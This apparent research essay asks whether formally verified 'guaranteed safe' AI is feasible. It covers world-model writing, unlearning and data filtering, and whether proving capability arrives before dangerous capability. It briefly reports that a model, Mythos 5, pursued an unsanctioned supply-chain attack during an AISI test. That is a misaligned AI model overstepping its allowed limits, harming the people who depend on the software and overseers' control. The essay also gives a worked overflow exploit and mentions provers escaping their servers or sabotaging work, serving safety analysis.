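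Such a foundation could make modelling easier for a weaker AI, because software could catch parts that don't fit together. The software couldn't detect that a model leaves out something important, such as rain. The plan relies on people to find these omissions and funds tools to show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. For models of epidemics or the climate, it suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness.

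ARIA set aside £18 million to fine-tune AI models for this work, but later moved the money to the tools because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. The programme therefore seems to expect general-purpose models to do much of the writing. Ammann assumes nobody will have to trust these models blindly, but lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

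### What language models have managed so far

Most of the direct evidence on how well language models write world models comes from games. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that turns written rules and records of play into a Python program, which a conventional planner uses to choose moves. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. Four of the games were new, so the language model couldn't have memorised programs for them.

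Aguilar Martín got a similar result in Connect Four, where a planner using a program written by a language model beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1. The study's language model calls cost about $2 in total. With a correct world model, ordinary search can supply much of the skill, so the AI that writes the world model doesn't have to be good at playing the game.

It is less clear how small that AI can be. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, on programs for 23 games and tested it on seven others. Each model wrote 25 programs per game and could not correct them. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

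| Model | Well-formed code | Random play | Rules of the game | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 77.5% | 70.2% | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 86.3% | 75.1% | 14.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 84.6% | 33.8% | 14.0% |

The random-play tests check basic properties, for example that the program doesn't crash and that a finished game offers no more moves. The last column covers only games with hidden information, such as card games. In these games, the program has to work out what could have happened from what one player has seen.

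Training brought the small model fairly close to GPT-4o at writing code that runs, but its code still followed the rules less than half as often as GPT-4o's. In some programs, the small model commented that the hidden-information function was too hard and wrote a simplified one. Neither model passed any of the rules tests for the card game gin rummy.

These results don't establish a minimum model size. Both models are old, neither could use error messages, and a frontier model wrote the rule tests, which may contain mistakes. On one board game, the trained 3B model passed 34.4% of the rule tests, while GPT-4o passed 19.2%. Serapio and colleagues did not test whether a planner could play well with any of the programs.

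In these experiments, the AI mostly had to translate rules that people had already written. Working out the rules from observations is closer to science, and AI has done much worse at it. When Aguilar Martín left a rule out of the written description, neither the large nor the small GPT-5-series model recovered it, even from examples chosen to show its effect. Adding artificial examples made the programs worse.

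In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that imitate Atari games, using recorded play and some information about the objects on screen. On Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, the programs predicted the next state correctly 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method. That is rapid progress, but a model that is wrong about half the time can't support a safety proof. Newer frontier models may do better at both tasks. None of these experiments tested whether an AI can notice what is missing from a model of a physical system.

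### Simulate the body, or keep a list

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of formal verification for AI safety, and much of Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers it. Dickson argued that any proof would be about a "severely simplified" picture of the world, and that an accurate prediction also needs complete data about the starting conditions. His example was the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had formally verified that the onboard software was free of certain errors, but nobody had proved anything about the landing itself.

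Ammann agrees that a guarantee is only about a model, but replies that the model can be accurate without being exact. Proving that a temperature stays below 50 degrees doesn't require predicting the temperature or measuring every starting condition. Dickson also describes the approach as promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin_Martinez_Suñe replies that a specification can allow some probability of harm, so the guarantee may be an upper limit on the risk.

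These replies work if someone can find bounds that are true and tight enough to be useful, which critics doubt. One commenter on Ammann's essay, who had attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted, called that claim "risible". The commenter liked run-time monitoring but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. But if a guarantee depends on assumptions, that is a good reason to monitor them.

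The two sides disagree most clearly about machines that make DNA to order. Dickson thought predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body in molecular detail. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, so simulating a whole body is far out of reach.

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the machine needs to answer a much easier question. One could rule out infection by checking that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it doesn't cover toxins, which can do harm without a virus. Ammann concedes that even this check is too hard at present. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biology such proposals need is "so wildly past the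 state of the art" that he has trouble describing it.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggested in a comment that the machine should make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof would then cover only the machine and its list, so it would require no biology. The board would do the scientific work, and researchers who wanted a new sequence would have to wait for its approval. The proposals that need less science also block more useful work.

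Dickson also argued that AI would help greatly with modelling only once it was superintelligent, if ever, because human experts had already spent decades on the underlying science. Ammann thought it reasonable to expect useful tools much sooner. The cost of proofs has fallen sharply since then, but that is only weak evidence about modelling.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies more generally to the claim that the world is too complex to model. It argues that an AI able to take control from people would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This is a good argument that the models can exist, but it gives little reason to think a weak AI could write them, because its only example is an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. A safety model also has to cover every plan the AI might try, while an attacker only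 needs to predict well how one plan will go.

### What a narrow domain saves and costs

Ammann considers the approach a good fit for power grids, supply chains and other areas with solid science and little chaos. Restricting it to these areas lowers how capable the AI must be, because textbooks contain the equations and operators know their own equipment. Much of the remaining work is translating that knowledge into a formal model, and language models translated written game rules fairly well. With expert review, a model well below the frontier might be good enough, though nobody in these studies tested one on a real grid.

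The restriction also rules out many of the uses that make advanced AI attractive. The commenter who called the bounds risible complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite current and near-future AI in general to argue that it is important. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover. Hatfield-Dodds thinks relying on verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

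Ammann answers that the benefits of many narrow applications can add up, and that securing software and infrastructure would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do. ARIA is looking for applications that could each be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Such narrow applications would bring a substantial benefit, but they don't include a general assistant that advises people on whatever they ask.

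Even in a narrow domain, someone with broad knowledge has to notice what the model omits. A grid modeller, for example, has to consider storms, sabotage, software updates and tired operators. Experts and records of past accidents can supply much of this knowledge, so the AI doesn't have to think of everything itself. But an AI that can find hazards people have missed would need to know a great deal about how grids fail, and that knowledge would also help someone plan an attack.

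## Can skill at formal reasoning be separated from dangerous capabilities?

To model a power grid well, an AI has to know how grids fail, but an AI that only proves theorems about the model may not need that knowledge. Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI have argued that a theorem prover could be very powerful without being dangerous. They might mean that skill at proving theorems can exist without dangerous capabilities, that training an AI on proofs doesn't produce such capabilities, or that developers can remove them from an AI that has both.

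Provers that learned from axioms or random diagrams show that some proving skill can exist without knowledge of the world. But they can't verify real software, and they don't show how proof training affects a model that has already read much of the internet. Most provers now in use started as models of this kind.

### What practice at mathematics does to other skills

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. All were good at mathematics, but most did not transfer their gains to other subjects. The training method seemed to matter most. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually improved in other subjects too, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at simpler tasks such as following instructions.

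The models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of a general model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer, and another to imitate solutions written by a larger model. The table shows their scores in per cent.

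| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning questions (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

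To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues divide a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

On other reasoning tasks, the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored about 80. Almost nine-tenths of its gain came from the planning questions, where the original model did so badly that it may have been failing to answer in the expected format. The gain in coding is smaller but more convincing, since the original model could already write some working code.

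Reinforcement learning also changed the model's word choice much less than imitation did, and the words it affected most were logical ones such as "but" and "so". It therefore probably strengthened general habits of reasoning, which the model could apply to what it had already read about code.

This is evidence against the claim that proof training doesn't affect other skills, although the problems required short final answers instead of formal proofs, and nobody tested the models on hacking. Developers also can't rely on imitation to keep a prover narrow, because it improved planning and science about as much as reinforcement learning did, even though it made the model worse at coding.

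Axiom Math has reported a similar effect in a formal prover. According to The Indian Express's *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), the company's prover learned from proofs of mathematical problems and then scored highly on a standard test of code verification. Axiom had good reason to publicise the result, since it was announcing $200 million of new investment at the time and its investors hope to sell code verification. But the claim is plausible, because Leanstral 1.5, which Mistral also trained mainly for mathematics, found real bugs in open-source code.

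A provable-safety scheme that uses mathematical provers on software needs skill at proving theorems to transfer to proving programs correct. But if practice on theorems improves a model's ability to verify programs, it probably also makes the model better at noticing errors in them.

### Can developers train a strong but narrow model?

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied whether a network can learn one difficult skill without learning others. They trained networks to determine whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions of a bit string was odd or even. Some networks trained only on this task, while others also trained on four easier versions of it, each using only four of the 16 positions.

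With the easier tasks included, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one. Without them, none of 40 did, even though they spent all their practice on it. The easier tasks help because the hard one is built from them. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the answers for the four groups, written as 0 for even and 1 for odd, the full answer is

$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 \bmod 2.$$

A network that already knows the four answers has to combine only four bits instead of 16.

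Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Proving a theorem in algebra does build on simpler skills, but those are mostly mathematical, so a prover for algebra may need broad mathematics but not virology. A prover for software would probably need to understand a wide range of programs, including how they fail.

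Developers could instead start with a general model and remove the capabilities they don't want. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family. A little retraining often restored some skill at the other family. An extra round of training that pushed unneeded connections towards zero solved this problem in the small networks.

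Michaud and colleagues also pruned a language model to specialise it in Python. After some retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant, so the model had no obvious set of "Python neurons" to keep. Pruning still produced a small Python model more efficiently than training one from scratch. But they didn't check which other skills the pruned model still had, so we can't conclude from this experiment that pruning makes a model safer.

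### Keeping hazardous text out of training

Removing a subject from the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The stricter version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training documents. In the other version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

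The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no observed loss in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing material back into them, using 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models remained resistant to this training after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred.

The team measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which are a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original set, so they removed questions that models could guess. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

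Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering training data could remove medicine from a model while keeping the closely related subject of biology. They filtered individual tokens, which let them cut one phrase from an otherwise harmless page. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. It scored around chance on medical exams, slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, and no worse on other sciences. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny compared with frontier ones.

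Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who wants several versions of a model must train each one separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding a small removable module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. The virology module, for example, always learns from training text about virology, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. To get a model without virology, the developer switches that module off.

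One training run gave results close to those of five separately filtered models, with about a fifth of the computation, and this held for models of up to 5 billion parameters. Cybersecurity was one of the removable subjects, but its data consisted of research papers, while most ordinary code stayed in the shared part. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such papers, and a model that does this badly can still find a flaw in a program. They warn that clean separation may be impossible with any method if a wanted and an unwanted capability overlap heavily.

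### Unlearning

The most convenient option for a developer who already has a strong general prover would be unlearning, which is further training that tries to remove a capability from a finished model. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unlearning greatly lowered a model's scores on questions about offensive cybersecurity, with little effect on its general knowledge or answers to harmless computing questions. But *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that standard methods tend to damage harmless science too, because harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary and ways of reasoning.

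Unlearning is also easy to undo. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times fewer tokens to restore medical knowledge after unlearning than after their strongest kind of filtering. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, about half a million tokens of further training reversed most of the effect of unlearning.

Ordinary training can restore what unlearning suppressed, which matters even to a developer who keeps a prover on its own servers and may not worry about attackers retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge. A developer who uses unlearning to suppress a model's hacking skill and then trains the model on proofs about software could therefore unintentionally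 restore some of that skill.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) suggests a remedy: train a new model on the outputs of the unlearned one. The new model picks up the wanted behaviour but not the hidden capabilities. This fits well with how developers already make small provers. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and no more than 500 steps of retraining.

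### A failed proof can be an attack

Cybersecurity is the hardest case because the same reasoning can verify a program or break it. Suppose a program stores each message in a 64-byte space. A message has a 4-byte header and $n$ bytes of text, where $n$ is between 0 and 255. The program first checks that the total fits, but it stores the total in a single byte, so 256 wraps round to 0. To prove that the program never writes outside the space, a prover has to show that

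$$(n+4) \bmod 256 \le 64 \;\Rightarrow\; n+4 \le 64.$$

This is false because if $n = 252$, the stored total is 0, so the check passes and the program writes 256 bytes into a space for 64. A prover that works out why the proof fails has found a message that an attacker could send.

Let $B(x)$ mean that input $x$ makes the program do something forbidden. A safety proof establishes $\forall x\, \neg B(x)$, while an attacker looks for an $x$ that shows $\exists x\, B(x)$. Exactly one of these statements is true, so when a proof attempt stalls, it makes sense to look for a counterexample. Verification finds bugs this way, as it did in xv6. Training a prover not to find counterexamples would make it safer, but the prover would also waste time trying to prove false lemmas, and its users would remain unaware of real flaws.

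Filtering training data is unlikely to help much with this kind of reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge because it comes from a small share of the training documents. Finding that $n = 252$ passes the check takes arithmetic and an understanding of code, which a software prover also needs. The prover must also be given the program it is verifying, so developers can't withhold the program as they can withhold papers on dangerous viruses.

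To turn the bug in the example into a successful attack, the attacker would still have to choose extra bytes that did something useful, get past the computer's other defences, and perhaps combine several flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) distinguish between finding and exploiting bugs for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release. Mythos could find complex vulnerabilities, but the researchers were most concerned that it could turn them into working exploits and combine those into complete attacks.

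Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes a test that graded models on a scale from reaching the vulnerable code to taking full control of the system. Only Mythos took full control. Finding flaws and exploiting them are therefore separable to some extent. A prover that works on source code may need to know little about exploitation. The separation is less clear for a proof like xv6's, which covers compiled code and requires detailed knowledge of memory and processor instructions, as exploits often do.

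Anthropic tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's hacking skill while keeping its general ability, saying at release that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. Aria used Opus 4.7 for its proofs about Iris, so the model was still a very good prover after this training. This is the closest thing to a practical example of the separation that provable safety needs, but it is weak evidence that the effort worked. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos in general, and a weaker model would probably be worse at hacking even without special training.

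Anthropic also said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos to hack, and that its hacking skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Training for software proofs aims at much the same improvements. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites some sceptics who think Mythos is less exceptional than people have claimed, since GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests. If they are right, strong hacking skill is more common among frontier models than Anthropic's account suggests, and it is harder to find a capable prover that lacks this skill.

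GPT-5.5 also shows that hacking and proving are different skills, since it did badly on VeriContest's proofs without feedback. But a provable-safety scheme needs a strong software prover that is bad at hacking, and none of these studies has produced a model shown to be both. Researchers could remove exploit code and descriptions of attacks from a model's training data, keep ordinary programs and proofs, and then test that model on both verification and hacking, with the same tools and number of attempts.

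### Biology, persuasion and autonomy

Biology overlaps with proof far less. Proving a theorem about an operating system requires no knowledge of how a virus infects a cell, and the filtering experiments suggest that developers can remove much of this knowledge without harming unrelated skills. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score on medical questions by less than three points. Biology would matter more if the scheme needed a biological world model, for example to control a machine that makes DNA. Developers could then give the biology to a separate model and give the prover only the finished equations.

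Persuasion has little to do with proof either, since a kernel rejects an invalid step however it is presented. Persuasion would be harder to filter out of training data than biology, because almost every kind of writing includes attempts to persuade. Developers can more easily restrict whom the prover communicates with. A prover that sends only Lean code to a kernel has little chance to influence anyone, while an agent that writes long design documents for its supervisors, as the agents on xv6 did, has more.

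Autonomous action overlaps with writing large proofs more than either of these capabilities does. Proving one lemma takes little autonomy, but the agents that verify whole systems edit files, run commands and recover from mistakes for hours without help. Developers train agents to do this because it makes them better at the work. Dividing a project into small lemmas and giving each to a fresh prover would reduce the need for autonomy, but a person or model would still have to plan the division.

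### Drexler's case for narrow services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler proposed that people could get the benefits of general intelligence from many AI services, each with a bounded task, instead of from a single general agent. Michaud and colleagues cite the report for the idea that acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, so people may be less likely to lose control of a collection of narrow tools.

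Proof search suits this proposal unusually well. A proof-search service receives a formal statement and a budget, and returns a proof or nothing. It needs no lasting goals or internet access, and its users can check any proof without trusting the service.

The usual objection to separating them is that general models outperform narrow ones. Michaud and colleagues write that the most competent systems in any domain are now general, and that most specialised models are general models with extra training. Results from provers largely support this, since general models beat the specialised provers of 2025 on real Lean projects. AlphaGeometry is an exception, since its small model did better than GPT-4, but geometry suits narrow training unusually well.

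A service doesn't have to use the best model available, though. If a narrow prover is good enough for most lemmas in a project, a developer can use it even if a general model would finish sooner. The objection is stronger for work that no narrow model can yet do, such as designing the invariants for an operating system.

Drexler's argument also applies to two kinds of narrowness. A model can be narrow because it lacks other skills, or developers can restrict a general model to receiving statements and returning proofs. The second arrangement is much easier to build with current models. It would produce the same proofs, but the model would still have its dangerous capabilities, so safety would depend on how well the developers had blocked every other way for it to act.

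## Which arrives first, the capability to verify or the capability to do harm?

If developers can't reliably separate skill at proof from dangerous capabilities, the order in which models acquire them matters a lot. If the dangerous capabilities come first, developers have to run a dangerous model or wait until a safer one is good enough at proof.

### Proof, from olympiads to an operating system

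Competitions give the clearest dates for progress in proof, because their problems are new each year. The first such date is July 2024, when AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They fell one point short of gold (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026). AlphaProof solved three of the problems, including the hardest that year, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

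Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 maths olympiad, enough for gold (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which no kernel can check. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that reached the same level by solving five of the six problems with proofs in Lean.

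The Putnam competition followed in December 2025. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that a proctor gave the company the problems as the exam began. The company's system, AxiomProver, proved eight of the 12 in Lean before time ran out and the other four later. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that an open-source agent from Project Numina also solved all 12.

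One of these problems shows what the prover could contribute. The task is to find the smallest $k$ for which 2,025 $k \times k$ matrices can be arranged in a circle so that two different matrices commute (give the same product in either order) exactly when they are neighbours. Axiom's mathematicians found only makeshift constructions, for up to ten matrices. AxiomProver used matrices that project space onto a line. Two such projections commute only if their lines are perpendicular or identical, so it was enough to find a circle of 2,025 lines in three-dimensional space, each perpendicular to its two neighbours and to no other line. Most of the Lean proof checks that a particular choice of lines meets this condition.

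Another proof, which people could sketch in a couple of paragraphs, took 518 minutes and 2,054 lines of Lean. Large software proofs involve similar bookkeeping. But a competition supplies the statement to prove, while the agents that verified xv6 had the most trouble choosing the right abstractions.

Provers solved nearly all of PutnamBench soon afterwards. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports 637 of 672 problems solved in December 2025, at about $54 each. Logical Intelligence (2026) says its system had solved 668 by May 2026. DeepSeek's largest prover had already solved about 7% of the benchmark in April 2025, so the company is wrong to claim in the same announcement that the best provers solved less than 2% "as recently as last summer". On VeriSoftBench, a test of software verification, the company reports 94% for its own system and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

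In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (the owner of RedNote), announced perfect scores at the IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so well, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). The first proof of a complete Unix-like operating system, xv6, came in September.

### Danger, by companies' ratings and government tests

The dates when AI becomes dangerous rest more on judgment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, rates a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could operate a computer, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied both ratings as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. On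 1 September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. In April 2026, it found that Claude Mythos Preview was a significant improvement on these ranges and the first model to complete one from start to finish. GPT-5.5 became the second within weeks.

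Models were also finding flaws in real software by then. Ammann's programme at ARIA cites 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high-severity. More recently, the danger has also come from what models do without instructions. In October 2026, AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others depend on) during one of the institute's tests.

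| Date | Proof | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Silver level at the IMO, partly in Lean | |
| July 2025 | Gold level at the IMO | OpenAI's first High rating in biology |
| December 2025 | All 12 Putnam problems in Lean | |
| February 2026 | | OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity |
| April 2026 | | First model completes an AISI cyber range |
| July 2026 | Perfect scores at the IMO | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
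| September 2026 | Proof of xv6 | OpenAI's first Critical rating in cybersecurity |

### The order depends on the thresholds

Which capability came first depends on the threshold chosen for each. For proof, a loose threshold might be formal proofs at olympiad level, which AI reached in July 2024, and a strict one might be the proof of an operating system. For danger, a loose threshold might be OpenAI's first High rating and a strict one its first Critical rating. Pairing each proof threshold with each danger threshold gives four different answers.

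| | Loose threshold for danger (July 2025) | Strict threshold for danger (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold for proof (July 2024) | Proof came first by 12 months | Proof came first by 26 months |
| Strict threshold for proof (September 2026) | Danger came first by 14 months | Both came in the same month |

An optimist and a pessimist can therefore cite the same events for opposite conclusions. The thresholds that matter are the minimum skill a scheme needs and the minimum level of danger that makes its prover risky to run. Olympiad problems are too low a bar for verifying an operating system. A High rating in biology matters little for a prover that handles only Lean code. Its operators should worry more about whether it can break out of its server or sabotage their work, so the AISI range is probably a better threshold for danger. With the range as the threshold for harm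 and xv6 as the threshold for verification, the capability to do harm arrived five months before the capability to verify.

For smaller jobs, the capability to verify can arrive before the capability to do harm. The skill to solve Putnam problems in Lean, for example, arrived four months earlier. But nobody has yet shown that any model can verify an operating system without expert guidance or write a reliable world model of a power grid.

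The dates could easily be off by some months. They record when someone announced a result, and companies often have a model well before they release it. They also depend on how much computation the testers allowed. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computation changes both how capable a model seems and how fast the frontier seems to move. Proof scores also depend on the harness. General-purpose models could prove fewer than 10% of olympiad-style problems in Lean in one attempt, but 70% when *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) had them split each problem up and work with Lean's feedback.

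The same experiment helps explain why the two series have drawn together. AlphaProof could do little except prove theorems, so progress in proof in 2024 didn't produce a dangerous model. By 2026, general-purpose models in a good harness could beat a specialised system that had reached gold-medal standard. The specialised system solved only 48% of the problems Kung and colleagues gave them. When a general-purpose model improves, one release can advance both series.

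### ARIA's £18 million change of course

The UK research agency ARIA had to bet on how these capabilities would develop. Ammann now directs its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was for contained frontier AI in a secure facility to produce narrower AI systems with mathematical guarantees. In June 2025, the programme invited applications for a single £18 million award for its machine-learning part.

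The money could go only to a non-profit organisation in the UK, with world-class cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that its AI served humanity. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million elsewhere. The grant-listing site fundsforNGOs describes the work as adapting mainstream frontier models, partly so that they could write formal world models.

ARIA announced in November 2025 that it had cancelled the award. David "davidad" Dalrymple, then the programme's director, gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and results from tests by the non-profit METR had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would "come online soon by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He told colleagues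 that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once. Dalrymple places this conversation shortly before the 1 October application deadline, so ARIA probably decided well before the announcement.

Dei Vilkinsons, whose company HASH works on Ammann's programme, says the programme no longer considers fine-tuned models a prerequisite for using its mathematical tools.

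The £18 million now goes to those tools. Ammann's plan includes a database built for large numbers of AI agents rather than for people. Each agent searches for proofs on its own copy, and the database can reject a new theorem submitted without a valid proof. The tools should also handle certificates for systems that contain neural networks. One kind of certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity $V(x)$ that never rises while the system runs. If every dangerous state has $V(x) > c$ and the system starts with $V(x) \le c$, it can never reach a dangerous state. As with a proof, an AI searches for $V$ and a small trusted program checks it.

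Dalrymple also widened the programme's aims from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware. He favoured a verified firewall as the first demonstration, to protect connections between, for example, parts of a power grid. ARIA will publish the tools, and he hopes that AI companies will use them to train models, because a proof-checking kernel is much harder to fool than a set of tests. Such training would probably speed up progress in proof, and perhaps in finding flaws.

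A second change followed in 2026. According to its page, Ammann's programme will not hold its planned second funding round for physical applications and will concentrate on cybersecurity. The original plan relied on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which the programme now considers false. Ammann also thinks it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper. The programme has therefore moved from containing dangerous AI towards protecting society from AI that others already have.

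In May 2026 Ammann's programme offered £20 million, separate from the £18 million, for teams that use AI to build and verify security-critical software. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and in each cycle an independent team tries to break what they have built. In its call for proposals, the programme justifies using frontier models with the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The programme was still accepting proposals in the autumn.

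Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for proof search. Within a year, general-purpose models could prove more than a thousand theorems about short programs and, with expert guidance, verify an operating system. The evidence is much weaker for world models, which the cancelled work also covered. ARIA also gave up the chance to set the security and governance rules for an organisation that would have adapted the AI itself. Its teams now depend on models from companies whose rules it cannot set.

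### Late rather than never

Even if frontier models became dangerous before any trusted model could write the proofs, the proofs might only be delayed. Cheap and open models tend to catch up with last year's frontier, so builders could wait for a harmless model that can do what only a dangerous one could do before. The Haiku results fit this pattern, since Haiku 4.5 proved none of Asymptotic's theorems and Haiku 5.5 proved all ten in the main comparison.

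The Nemotron system built by Moshkov and colleagues is a more prominent example. At the 2026 IMO it officially scored 30 points, one more than gold required, a year after closed models first reached gold. Anyone can download its models, but they have 550 billion parameters each, and the system used about 4,800 hours of computation on advanced Nvidia chips, so repeating the result would be expensive.

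Nemotron also wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Its models scored one another's proofs, which implied a total of about 32 points. Both they and a separate panel of AI judges gave too much credit for two problems on which the official graders gave only one point each. The result is good evidence that open models catch up in mathematical reasoning, but it doesn't measure how far behind they are in Lean.

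Dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models too. In July 2026 AISI reported that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open models will match Astra between January and April 2027.

Whether waiting produces a trusted prover depends on both delays. Suppose frontier models reach the necessary skill at proof at time $t_P$ and a dangerous level at time $t_D$, and cheaper models reach the same levels after delays of $\ell_P$ and $\ell_D$. Cheaper models will be able to do the work before they become dangerous only if

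$$t_P + \ell_P < t_D + \ell_D.$$

If the two delays are equal, cheaper models acquire the capabilities in the same order as frontier models did. Builders who wait then get a prover that is cheaper but still dangerous.

If xv6 is the threshold for proof and the AISI range is the threshold for danger, $t_P$ is five months after $t_D$. If $\ell_D$ is four to seven months, cheaper models would then have at most two months to catch up in proof, which seems unlikely. For Putnam-level proofs, $t_P$ is four months before $t_D$, so cheaper models would have eight to eleven months. About seven months after December 2025, Leanstral 1.5, which is free, came fairly close to that month's best PutnamBench score. It may therefore have reached this level before open models became dangerous, although nobody has published a test of Leanstral on a cyber range.

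These calculations are rough, but a very short gap would be enough. A model doesn't gain the ability to hack just because time passes, so builders who find one that is both capable and harmless can keep using it after its successors become dangerous. They would only have to retest it whenever they gave it a better harness or more computation.

### What a delay costs

How much the wait matters depends on whose AI the scheme is for. A company that wants guarantees for its own future systems can postpone deploying them until a trusted prover is ready. It loses money and perhaps its lead over competitors by waiting, but the proofs will be just as useful once it has them.

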